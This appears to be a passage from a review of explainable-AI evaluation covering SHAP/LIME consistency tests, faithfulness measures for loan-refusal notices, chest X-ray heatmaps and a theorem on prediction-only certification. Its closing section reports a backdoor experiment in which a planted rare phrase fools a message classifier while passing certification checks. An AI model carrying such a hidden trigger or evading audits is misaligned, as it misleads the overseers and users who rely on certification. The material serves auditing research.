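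One of his controls is also weaker than it looks. Pairs of XGBoost models trained with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, which he takes as evidence that random variation in training explains none of the disagreement. But the seed only affects XGBoost when training uses random sampling, so each pair was probably the same model trained twice.

### Metamorphic testing

Software testers use metamorphic testing when they do not know the correct output. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 0.7 and π − 0.7. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this idea to explanations by checking whether a model's attributions fit its responses to small changes in the input, and whether near-equivalent models are consistent with each other.

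They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's. This left 16 models for California Housing, which has 8 features for predicting house prices, and 27 for Wine Quality, which has 11 chemical features for predicting tasters' scores. The table shows how often SHAP and LIME violated each expected relation on 50 test cases per dataset.

| Expected relation | Housing: SHAP, LIME | Wine: SHAP, LIME |
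|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6%, 6% | 26%, 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1%, 2% | 14%, 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76%, 72% | 66%, too few pairs |
| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has almost no effect | 33%, 30% | 28%, 26% |
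| The top two features' effects are in the same ratio as their attributions | 51%, 33% | 70%, 69% |

The rates for models with different top features are the most relevant to the bank. If the models' responses were unrelated to the explanations, each model would pass its half of the check about half the time. Both would then pass in about a quarter of pairs, and the other 75% would be violations. The observed rates are close to 75%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explainer rather than the models. The evidence is thin, because SHAP gave different top features in only 10% to 12% of pairs, and LIME in 3% or less.

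A correct explanation can still produce a violation. In the credit model f, an applicant might have an income 0.1 above average and a debt ratio 1 above average. SHAP correctly gives −4 × 0.1 = −0.4 for income and 2 × 1 = 2 for the debt ratio, so the debt ratio ranks first. But a small increase in income changes the output twice as much as an equal increase in the debt ratio. SHAP measures how much each feature moves this applicant's output away from the average, whereas the test measures how steeply the output responds to changes in each feature. Some of the violations may come from this mismatch.

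### Why agreement is not correctness

With LIME, all 27 wine models had the same top feature in almost every test case. That feature may really dominate, or LIME's simple local formulas may hide differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right, and they describe their method as a test of consistency, not correctness.

Models that really use the same features can still all be wrong, because they learned from the same data. Suppose the bank's records include a code that staff enter only after a borrower has missed a payment. Every accurate model will rely on that code. The explanations will agree, R will be close to 1 and retraining will change nothing. New applicants have no such code, so all the models will fail on them. To find the fault, someone has to know when staff enter the code, or test the models on applications as they stood on the day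 of the decision.

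## Choosing among faithfulness measures for loan-refusal reasons

A US bank that refuses a loan because of a model's score has to tell the applicant why. So it needs to know which explanation reflects its model, but the published measures of faithfulness can give opposite results.

### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. Regulation B, administered by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the details. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must include the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

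The regulator's official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is stricter about accuracy than about method:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.
- The lender must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
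- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

Under Appendix C to Regulation B, a lender also cannot just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If it considers only references from banks, for example, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB accepts various methods of selecting reasons and describes two. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants at or just above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented scorecard (utilisation is the share of available credit that the applicant is using):

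| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the passing score | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 (10 short) | 45 (25 short) |
| Utilisation | 15 | 35 (20 short) | 38 (23 short) |
| Income | 10 | 15 (5 short) | 20 (10 short) |

Utilisation is the main reason by one method and credit history by the other.

Several recent regulatory changes have not altered what a refusal notice must contain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) gave guidance on refusals based on complex algorithms, but the agency withdrew it in May 2025. A rule in force since July 2026 removed the "effects test", which covered practices that unintentionally harm a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).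 Two organisations sued over the rule in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

A lender with a scorecard can see from the points where an applicant fell short. A boosted-tree model has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs an explainer to find the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), since withdrawn, says the notice giving those reasons is meant to deter discrimination and help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes. An unfaithful explainer defeats both purposes. An applicant given the wrong reasons might spend a year paying down a debt that hardly affected the score, and a lender could give a harmless reason for a refusal that was really based on a protected characteristic.

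### Three choices in every measure

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026 by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, asks how anyone could justify using one faithfulness measure rather than another. They show that a measure fixes three things: what the explanation is taken to claim about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

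faithfulness of e = A [ ℓ(s(x), s(x′), e) ], over comparison inputs x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, s is the model's score and x is the applicant's record. The rule ℓ grades the model's response at each altered record x′ according to the claim, ν determines which altered records to use, and A combines the grades. The researchers rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four are enough to show the differences:

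| Measure | Claim about the model | Comparisons | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The attributions predict how far the score moves | A chosen set of disturbances | Average squared gap |
| Faithfulness correlation | Groups with larger total attributions lower the score more when replaced | Random groups of a fixed size, set to reference values | Correlation |
| Deletion area | The score depends on the top-ranked features | Features removed in ranked order | Average remaining score |
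| Sufficiency | The named features are enough to support the output | One input that keeps only those features | None needed |

To prove that these differences matter, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four yes-or-no features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They scored three attributions, using the two top-ranked features for sufficiency and for comprehensiveness, a one-step form of the deletion test:

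| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency: output lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness: output lost when the top two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins on one measure. The model isn't eccentric either, since switching a feature on never lowers its output.

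Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures disagree because each defines a different quantity. They reject the explanation that researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness, since all eight measures share a standard of accuracy by checking a claim against the model's outputs. They also reject the explanation that the measures capture the same quantity with different errors. They conclude that "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement. A list of reasons may mean that the refusal depended on those factors or that those factors were enough for a refusal, and only the use of the explanation can determine which. On this view, more careful measurement will not reveal a single best measure.

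The agreement on a standard partly results from how the paper selected its measures. Its framework admits only measures that use the model's outputs on altered inputs, so it excludes tests that retrain the model, as well as the rival idea that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation. However, the paper limits its conclusion to the kind of measures it studied.

### The same reasons can pass one test and fail another

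Their case study is a procedure that Nair and colleagues developed at Wells Fargo for choosing refusal reasons. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then uses Baseline Shapley, a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with one approved reference profile, and reports the factors with the largest contributions.

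In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A delinquency (a missed payment) adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. If the reference profile has none of these problems and log-odds of 0, the applicant's log-odds are 9.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to history, 2 to utilisation, 3 to the delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries. A notice with two reasons therefore lists the delinquency and the inquiries.

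Now suppose the lender refuses anyone with a score above 3.5. A pass-or-fail form of sufficiency keeps only the named problems and checks whether the model would still refuse. A pass-or-fail form of the deletion test corrects the named problems and checks whether the model would now approve.

| | Delinquency and inquiries | Utilisation and delinquency | History and utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
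| Average Shapley contribution | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Score with only the named problems | 5.5: refused (pass) | 3: approved (fail) | 4: refused (pass) |
| Score after correcting the named problems | 4: refused (fail) | 2.5: approved (pass) | 5.5: refused (fail) |

The notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries is faithful if it means "these two problems were enough for a refusal", but not if it means "without these two problems, we would have approved you". The notice that names utilisation and the delinquency is faithful only in the second sense. An applicant could reasonably read either notice either way.

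Changing the comparisons can reverse a result even when the claim and the combination stay the same. If an auditor computes infidelity by correcting one problem at a time, the score falls by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The Shapley attribution (2, 2, 3, 2.5) then has an average squared gap of 2, while (4, 4, 3, 2.5) has a gap of zero. If the auditor corrects all four problems at once, the score falls by 9.5. The Shapley attribution adds up to exactly 9.5, so its gap is zero, while the other adds up to 13.5 and has a squared gap of 16.

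### What the purpose of a notice can justify

Shanklin and colleagues test the Wells Fargo procedure by rewriting it as a faithfulness measure. Its claim is that replacing more of the named factors lowers the score more. Its comparisons replace groups of factors with their reference values, and it combines the results by correlation. The weight on a group D, out of m factors, is

weight of D ∝ 1 / [C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|)]

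where C(m, |D|) is the number of groups of that size. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three gets twice the weight of each pair. The three notices in the example score 0.69, 0.60 and 0.43, in the same order as their Shapley contributions. For notices of equal length, the researchers prove that this agreement always holds.

They then look for reasons to accept the procedure's comparisons, starting with the reference profile. They argue that the reference should lie near the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. One of the CFPB's two methods uses such a benchmark, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know how they differ from someone who barely qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each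 predictor.

This is a good argument for preferring some references, but the law doesn't require them, since the CFPB also accepts comparison with all applicants. The argument also doesn't narrow the choice to one reference. In the example, an applicant whose only problem is a delinquency scores 3 and gets approved, and no approved applicant can be closer to the cut-off. Compared with that applicant, the delinquency contributes nothing and inquiries become the top reason, with 2.5. Compared with an approved applicant whose only problem is a short history, utilisation gets the whole joint effect of 4, and the notice lists utilisation and the delinquency. Averaging over many applicants near the cut-off would leave the lender less room to choose than picking one profile.

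The researchers find it harder to decide how to treat joint effects. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which is a reason to use Shapley contributions. But a notice doesn't have to state how much each factor contributed, so the law doesn't clearly support ranking factors by their shares. The aim of helping applicants is another reason against this ranking. Correcting utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the problems the notice names. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

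Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model adds 4 points if the history is short, utilisation is high, or both, and the applicant has both problems. Correcting only one leaves the 4 points in place, so the ranking would assign no effect to either factor, even though the two caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to justify it, and they don't propose a replacement.

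Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct mistakes. An applicant could then find and correct the wrong utilisation figure even if the notice omitted it.

### What remains open, and how a lender could exploit it

Purpose therefore settles only part of one choice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the claim and the combination for future work.

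The applicant's interests give some support to the claim "correct these and your chances improve". Deterring discrimination requires the lender to disclose what drove the decision, whether or not the applicant can change it, so the two aims can favour different reasons. Under either aim, a notice may omit a protected characteristic that had a small effect on the score, because the lender has to report only the principal reasons.

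The official interpretation seems to bear on how a measure should combine errors across factors, because a lender may not omit a principal reason and an average can hide such an omission. Suppose a model has 20 factors, and one attribution is right on 19 of them but gives zero to a factor worth 3 points. Its average squared error is 9/20 = 0.45. A second attribution that is wrong by 1 point on every factor has an average squared error of 1, so it scores worse even though it omits nothing important. Scoring by largest error reverses the order, since the first attribution's largest error is 3 points and the second's is 1. There is therefore a case for reporting the largest error alongside the average for refusal notices.

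With so many choices left open, a lender could easily pick a measure that makes its explanations look good. In the example, a lender whose software selects the delinquency and the inquiries can truthfully report that its notice passes a sufficiency test, while a competitor that names utilisation and the delinquency can truthfully report that its notice passes a deletion test. A lender can also compute all eight measures and publish the best result, even though one condition in the framework stops a measure from using extra model outputs to select its comparisons. The choice of reference profile gives the lender another way to improve its result, much like the choice of fill value in the wafer audit.

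Naming all four problems would avoid the conflict in this example, and Regulation B allows it, but most models have far more factors. As a more general safeguard, the lender can choose and justify the claim, comparisons and combination before it sees any scores. An auditor can then recompute the results with other defensible choices and report how many notices would change. Some reasons will probably also change when the lender retrains the model, even if it keeps the same measure.

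A notice that passes the chosen test may still name factors that are a poor basis for lending, because the lender must disclose the factors the model actually used, whether or not they are sensible.

### Documenting the choice

Three proposals from 2026 would make such choices easier to inspect. One is Gipiškis and Kurasova's Evaluation Card, the short form on which the inventor of a new metric describes its assumptions, known failures and loopholes. The inventor also states which property the metric measures, whether the evidence comes from automatic tests, ordinary users or experts at work, and which other metrics give conflicting results. If any do, the inventor must also state which property takes priority in the intended use, and why.

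That last field is the most relevant to the lender's problem. In a sample card for the deletion area, Gipiškis and Kurasova prioritize it over the insertion test when the user needs to know which features are *necessary* for the output, for example in a safety audit. The card also lists unnatural inputs and correlated features as known problems.

The cards have two weaknesses for this purpose. A metric's inventor fills in the card without knowing every later use, so a lender would have to redo the field on disagreement for its own notices. The template also has no field for whether high or low scores are better. The sample card describes a successful manipulation as achieving a "high" score, although a lower deletion area is better. The same kind of mistake undermined the food-security audit.

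The reporting checklist from Sarpong and Commey is for people who use attributions, so it suits a lender better. Its ten items fall into three groups:

- **The question:** the model and the exact output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the reference.
- **The method:** how the explainer represents a missing feature, which path or sampling scheme it uses, which mathematical guarantees hold, and how large the approximation error is.
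- **The evidence:** the result of at least one randomisation test, at least one faithfulness measure and one stability measure, and the known failure modes that apply.

The checklist items on the reference and on missing features cover much of what Shanklin and colleagues call the comparisons. No item covers why the chosen faithfulness measure suits the purpose, so a lender could complete the whole checklist using whichever measure makes its explanations look most faithful.

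Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with SHAP on a boosted-tree model that predicts loan defaults from 14 features, using a sample of 1,000 training records as the reference. They report that the explanation passes a randomisation test, that infidelity is 0.012 under small random noise, and that income and the debt ratio have a correlation of 0.71. They give no stability figure, so their example does not meet the checklist.

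The infidelity figure is also hard to interpret. A tree model's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its split points, so small noise may often leave the output unchanged. An attribution of zero for every feature could then also score very well. Replacing factors with the values of applicants near the approval threshold would be more informative for a refusal notice.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, consider a different use of explanations, in audits that check whether a system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. They derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 publications, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added one more after the survey. Under their explainability requirement, auditors should use explanation methods only when these help answer the question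 at hand, and should state what the methods can and cannot show. Because explanations can be unstable or misleading, auditors should not treat them as proof of what caused a failure. Under another requirement, auditors should support any claimed cause with test evidence.

About 81% of the practitioners' ratings were favourable, but only 8% of the people invited responded, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit. It is also unclear whether the practitioners endorsed the warning about proof, because it appears in the longer description of that requirement. Under the short version, the model's behaviour need only be explainable enough to support the audit.

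Suppose a lender's refusals double in one month and most of the notices name credit utilisation as the reason. The cause could be a fault in the credit bureau's data, a real rise in borrowing, or a change to another factor that interacts with utilisation. To find out, the lender could check the utilisation figures against the original account records, correct any errors and run the same applications through the model again.

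## Testing whether heatmaps reveal chest X-ray errors at a new hospital

A hospital often has no records for checking a doubtful chest X-ray reading, as a lender does for a doubtful refusal, so a warning that a particular reading is probably wrong would be valuable. The usual safeguard is to show a heatmap beside each reading, on the assumption that a radiologist will notice if the heatmap highlights the wrong place. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tests whether heatmaps can give that warning, which makes it a direct test of the narrower form of claim 3, failure detection.

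This testing is most needed when a hospital uses a model trained elsewhere. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) identifies differences between training data and deployment data as a main source of failures. Many of the resulting errors are silent, meaning the model's confidence is as high for the wrong answer as for a right one.

### Two models at three sites

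The researchers trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) to detect 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both models on 21,834 X-rays from other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The Stanford labels cover only eight of the findings, so each model made 303,768 decisions that could be checked. Panels of radiologists agreed on the labels for the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so they contain more mistakes.

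A model *flags* a finding when its score for that finding passes a threshold. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so there were many errors to detect.

The thresholds, tuned on NIH data, also worked badly elsewhere. DenseNet detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford. At Stanford, it still gave a random patient with oedema a higher score than one without it about 83% of the time. Across all eight findings, the published counts imply that DenseNet missed 595 of the 849 positive cases at Stanford.

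### Scoring heatmaps and errors

To score a heatmap without knowing the diagnosis, Chapagai and colleagues measured how far it concentrated on the chest. Software outlined the lungs and heart with a small border, and the researchers computed

concentration = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, the concentration is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. An evenly spread heatmap scores 1, and the maximum for this image is 2.

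They specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. Heatmaps for the same finding concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Wrong flags have less concentrated heatmaps than correct ones.
3. Adding concentration to the model's confidence improves failure detection at new hospitals.

The main measure of confidence was the decision margin, the distance between the model's probability p and its threshold t on a log-odds scale:

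margin = log[p/(1 − p)] − log[t/(1 − t)]

For p = 0.6 and t = 0.3, the margin is 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.25. For missed findings, where p is below t, the researchers used the margin's absolute value. As a second measure, they used how closely the model's probabilities for an X-ray matched those for its mirror image.

The failure-detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose three correct flags have concentrations of 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4, and two wrong flags have 1.6 and 1.3. The correct flag has the higher concentration in four of the six pairs, so the score is 0.67.

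### Results for flagged findings

The heatmaps did change between hospitals. DenseNet's heatmaps were less concentrated at Stanford for five of the six findings with enough flags, and in Hanoi for four of ten. The transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A hospital could perhaps use such changes to notice that its images differ from the training data, but the changes don't indicate whether the model has become less reliable.

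The table gives the failure-detection scores for flags. The last two columns are for detectors fitted on one half of the NIH test patients. The NIH rows show scores on the other half.

| Model and site | Heatmap concentration | Margin | Margin + mirror agreement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
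| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Concentration performed at or near chance everywhere except for DenseNet in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Adding concentration to the two confidence measures raised the score by at most 0.005 for flags, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site.

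The margin itself is only a modest signal of whether a flag is correct. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50%. At the NIH, choosing flags by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping them all.

Both models passed the randomisation test. After the researchers replaced the output layer's weights with random ones, the average rank correlation between old and new heatmaps was 0.03 for DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer. The failure therefore did not come from an explainer whose heatmaps did not depend on the model.

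### Why the check got worse in Hanoi

In the detector fitted on NIH data, concentration had a small negative weight (−0.071), so the detector rated a flag as slightly less likely to be correct when its heatmap was more concentrated. In Hanoi, DenseNet's flags were more often correct when their heatmaps were more concentrated. The detector therefore adjusted in the wrong direction, and its score fell from 0.669 to 0.646. LIME and SHAP heatmaps shifted the same way between the two sites, so the reversal isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

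The NIH pattern was barely distinguishable from chance, so "reversal" here does not mean two strong and opposite patterns. The detector's other input, mirror agreement, also transferred poorly. It scored 0.489 for DenseNet in Hanoi, where the margin alone would have been the best detector.

Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose every flag for an enlarged heart has a concentration of 1.9 and every flag for infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) has 1.4. Concentration then can't distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones within either finding. If half the flags for each finding are correct, the pooled score is 0.5. At another hospital, 80 of 100 heart flags and 20 of 100 infiltration flags might be correct, which gives a pooled score of 0.80 even though the heatmaps are no more informative.

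The Hanoi data fit this explanation. DenseNet flagged infiltration 195 times there, but only 58 X-rays showed it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong, and their heatmaps were among the least concentrated. When Chapagai and colleagues examined each finding separately, concentration beat chance at detecting errors in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site for DenseNet and in none of 23 for the transformer. The margin beat chance in 14 of the combinations for DenseNet and 18 for the transformer.

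Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi corrected the sign of the weight, which became +0.348, but the gain for flags was only 0.009, and its confidence interval included zero.

### Gains for missed findings

A model can also miss a finding that is present. DenseNet's heatmaps were more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives, the opposite of what was expected. The scores were 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, but a detector can reverse the signal, which turns 0.221 into 0.779. In most of these misses, the model found evidence in the chest but fell just short of the threshold. The margin also captures this, with scores of 0.697 to 0.842.

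With the NIH-fitted detector, adding concentration gained at most 0.008. After local refitting, the gains were larger:

| | DenseNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | +0.030 | +0.052 |
| Hanoi | +0.024 | no clear gain reported |

This is the best evidence in the study that heatmaps can add information beyond the model's confidence. But the refits were exploratory, and they require X-rays with known answers from the new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues think those cases are better used to retune the thresholds. The Stanford results support this view, because when a model misses 70% of positive cases, a new threshold is more useful than a slightly better way of ranking its misses.

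### The class score is an average of the heatmap

For some networks, the heatmap and the prediction are two views of the same numbers. DenseNet's last layer of filters produces 1,024 grids, each with 10 × 10 cells. Write Aₖ(u, v) for the value of grid k at cell (u, v). The network averages each grid, which is called average pooling, then multiplies the averages by weights wₖ and adds a constant b to get the class score z:

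z = b + Σₖ wₖ × [average of Aₖ(u, v) over all cells]

Averaging and adding can happen in either order, so

z = b + average over all cells of M(u, v), where M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(u, v)

M is the *class activation map*, and its average is the class score z minus a constant. Grad-CAM adds no information to M for such a network. The slope of z with respect to each cell of grid k is wₖ/100, so Grad-CAM's weights are the network's output weights divided by 100. Its heatmap is therefore M divided by 100, with negative values set to zero.

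With a four-cell grid and b = −1, the maps (8, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 8) both give z = 3 − 1 = 2. If only the first two cells cover the chest, the first heatmap lies wholly inside it and the second wholly outside. The score determines a map's total but not its location, so the identity doesn't make concentration redundant. The map (8, 4, −4, 0) scores only 1, but Grad-CAM would draw it exactly like the first because it hides negative values, which are evidence against the finding.

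The heatmap is computed from the same grids and weights as the score, so if the network mistakes a rib shadow for a nodule, the score rises and the heatmap highlights the rib. For flags, concentration was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so it could in principle have provided separate information about errors. It provided very little because the evidence for a false positive is usually in the chest too. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet's flags had heatmaps less concentrated than an even spread, and rejecting all of them could have caught at most about 6% of the wrong flags.

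The transformer has no pooling layer of this kind, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps were poor. But its LIME and SHAP concentrations also stayed close to chance at every site, so the negative result doesn't depend on the derivation.

Concentration on the chest is a coarse measure because a heatmap over the healthy lung scores as well as one over the diseased lung. In a comparison on Stanford X-rays, the brightest point of DenseNet's heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline of the finding 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists. A finer check might measure concentration on the heart for an enlarged heart and on the lungs for pneumonia. Disagreement between explainers is another untested signal. The study had no human readers, so it can't show how radiologists would interpret the heatmaps. Some of the NIH "errors" are also probably correct flags that the report-searching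 software marked wrong.

### How far to rely on confidence

Chapagai and colleagues recommend basing deployment monitoring on confidence, and earlier benchmarks support a simple measure of it, the model's highest class probability. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), none of the more advanced confidence scores consistently beat this measure across medical datasets. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reached the same result over a wider range of changes in the data.

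A given confidence score may not mean the same thing at a new hospital. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) measured calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, when a network trained on Stanford X-rays was tested on another collection. The error fell from 0.080 to 0.022 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but rose from 0.100 to 0.181 for fluid around the lungs. A rule such as "review every reading below 80% confidence" could therefore become stricter for one finding and laxer for another. Reviewing the least confident tenth of readings for each finding would avoid part of this problem, because it depends only on how the readings rank by confidence.

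The same paper also used heatmaps to compare models. For pneumothorax, its DenseNet model concentrated on the upper right lung, a pattern that suited the Stanford cases but failed on the new patients. A model with more spread-out heatmaps transferred better. This is evidence about claim 2, but it is only suggestive until someone tests it by altering images. It also explains one model's general weakness without identifying which patients that model would misdiagnose.

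### Two comparisons from other fields

How much explanations vary may be more useful than a single heatmap. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, measured this variation for networks trained on synthetic waveforms to recognise faults in electricity supply, such as a sag (a brief drop in voltage). In their main method, they drew 100 versions of a trained network with slightly different weights, all roughly compatible with the training data. For each version, they blanked out one stretch of the waveform at a time and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. They measured explanation variation as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting attributions.

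They compared it with predictive entropy, −Σ p log p over the class probabilities, which is zero when the network is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The scores measure how well each signal separated unfamiliar waveforms from familiar ones, and 0.5 again means chance. The ranges cover five ways of producing the alternative networks.

| Unfamiliar data | Predictive entropy | Explanation variation |
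|---|---|---|
| Supply at 47 Hz instead of 50 | 0.621–0.839 | 0.521–0.581 |
| Supply at 52 Hz | 0.740–0.883 | 0.343–0.549 |
| 104 field recordings | 0.939–0.996 | 0.539–0.728 |

The original network's entropy, used without any alternative versions of the network, scored 0.989 on the field recordings. Explanation variation did rise when the researchers added noise, from 0.83 on clean waveforms to 0.93 at the highest noise level, where accuracy had fallen from 99% to 15%. The researchers rescaled every explanation to run from 0 to 1, which left variation little room to rise further and may partly explain why it performed poorly.

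This experiment tests whether a signal detects unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't test whether the signal detects errors. A network can classify an unfamiliar waveform correctly, as Chen and colleagues' networks did with both real sags they illustrate. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* warns that a method that detects unfamiliar inputs well may not detect errors well.

A stock-price study, *Can News Predict the Market?* (Karaoglu and Gowda, 2026), appears more favourable to explanations. Karaoglu and Gowda used language models to predict from news articles whether a share would rise, fall or stay roughly level. Their software rated the evidence behind each prediction by counting warning signs, such as reliance on one news source or an answer that changed when five or fewer articles were removed. Predictions rated high were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 28.9% for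 medium and 26.3% for low. Always answering "level" would have been right 48.4% of the time.

The published percentages imply 83 high-rated cases, 90 medium and 19 low. Five of the 19 low-rated cases were correct, and one more correct case would have raised that group's accuracy above the medium group's. The difference in accuracy between the high-rated cases and the rest is more convincing, but it isn't clearly due to the explanations. One of the warning signs used in the rating is a narrow gap between the model's top two scores. That gap measures confidence, and Karaoglu and Gowda did not compare their rating with confidence alone.

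Their other results suggest that an even simpler rule, distrusting every predicted fall, would have separated good predictions from bad ones more sharply than the evidence rating did. The published scores imply that only 9 of the 70 predictions of a fall were correct (13%), compared with 63 of the 122 other predictions (52%).

### A theorem against relying on predictions

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, an August 2026 paper by Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, argues that monitoring predictions is not enough. Its theorem concerns every check computed from a model's inputs, outputs and correct labels on the data used for certification. These checks include accuracy, calibration, confidence and conformal coverage, which measures how often the set of possible labels returned by a model contains the right one.

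The theorem states that for any explanation gap β between 0 and 1, and any accuracy loss γ below one half, there are two models and two sets of conditions, certification and deployment, such that:

- every prediction-based check gives the two models identical results at certification
- the explanation fidelity of one model is 1 and that of the other is at most 1 − β
- the second model's accuracy in deployment is lower by at least γ

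The proof uses a feature, c in the running example, that is always zero in the certification data. The sound model is f = 4a + 2b + 0c and the compromised one is g = 4a + 2b − 6c, so their outputs match on every certification case. Once c can equal 1, a case with a = b = c = 1 scores 6 under f and 0 under g. A large enough hidden weight, with such cases common enough, produces any required gap. The paper defines fidelity as the cosine similarity between the two models' slopes, with signs ignored. Here the slopes are (4, 2, 0) and (4, 2, 6), which gives a fidelity of about 0.60.

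The clearest real counterparts are a planted backdoor trigger and a shortcut that rarely appears in the test data but becomes common in use. A second theorem covers features that are only nearly constant, and shows that prediction-based checks then differ slightly, though the difference can be arbitrarily small.

The theorem uses "explanation" in a special sense, and its check can distinguish the two models because it uses the model's slope for c directly. SHAP gives c an attribution of zero under both models for any certification case, because c never differs from its background value. A deletion test that fills with zeros would also miss the difference.

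Setting c to 1 and comparing the outputs would expose g without access to its weights. The paper's conclusion that detecting such a model requires access to its internal structure therefore holds only if the auditor never runs the model on unusual inputs.

### What its experiments found

In the main attack, Shakhovska and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely. They planted a rare phrase in some of the widely forwarded training messages, then added it to other messages to see whether it fooled the classifier. They also measured how far the classifier's weights had drifted from those of a clean reference model. The limit for certification was 0.20.

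| Share of messages with the phrase | Validation accuracy | Coverage | Explanation drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 90% | 0.098 | 28% |
| 15% | 75% | 89% | 0.105 | 66% |
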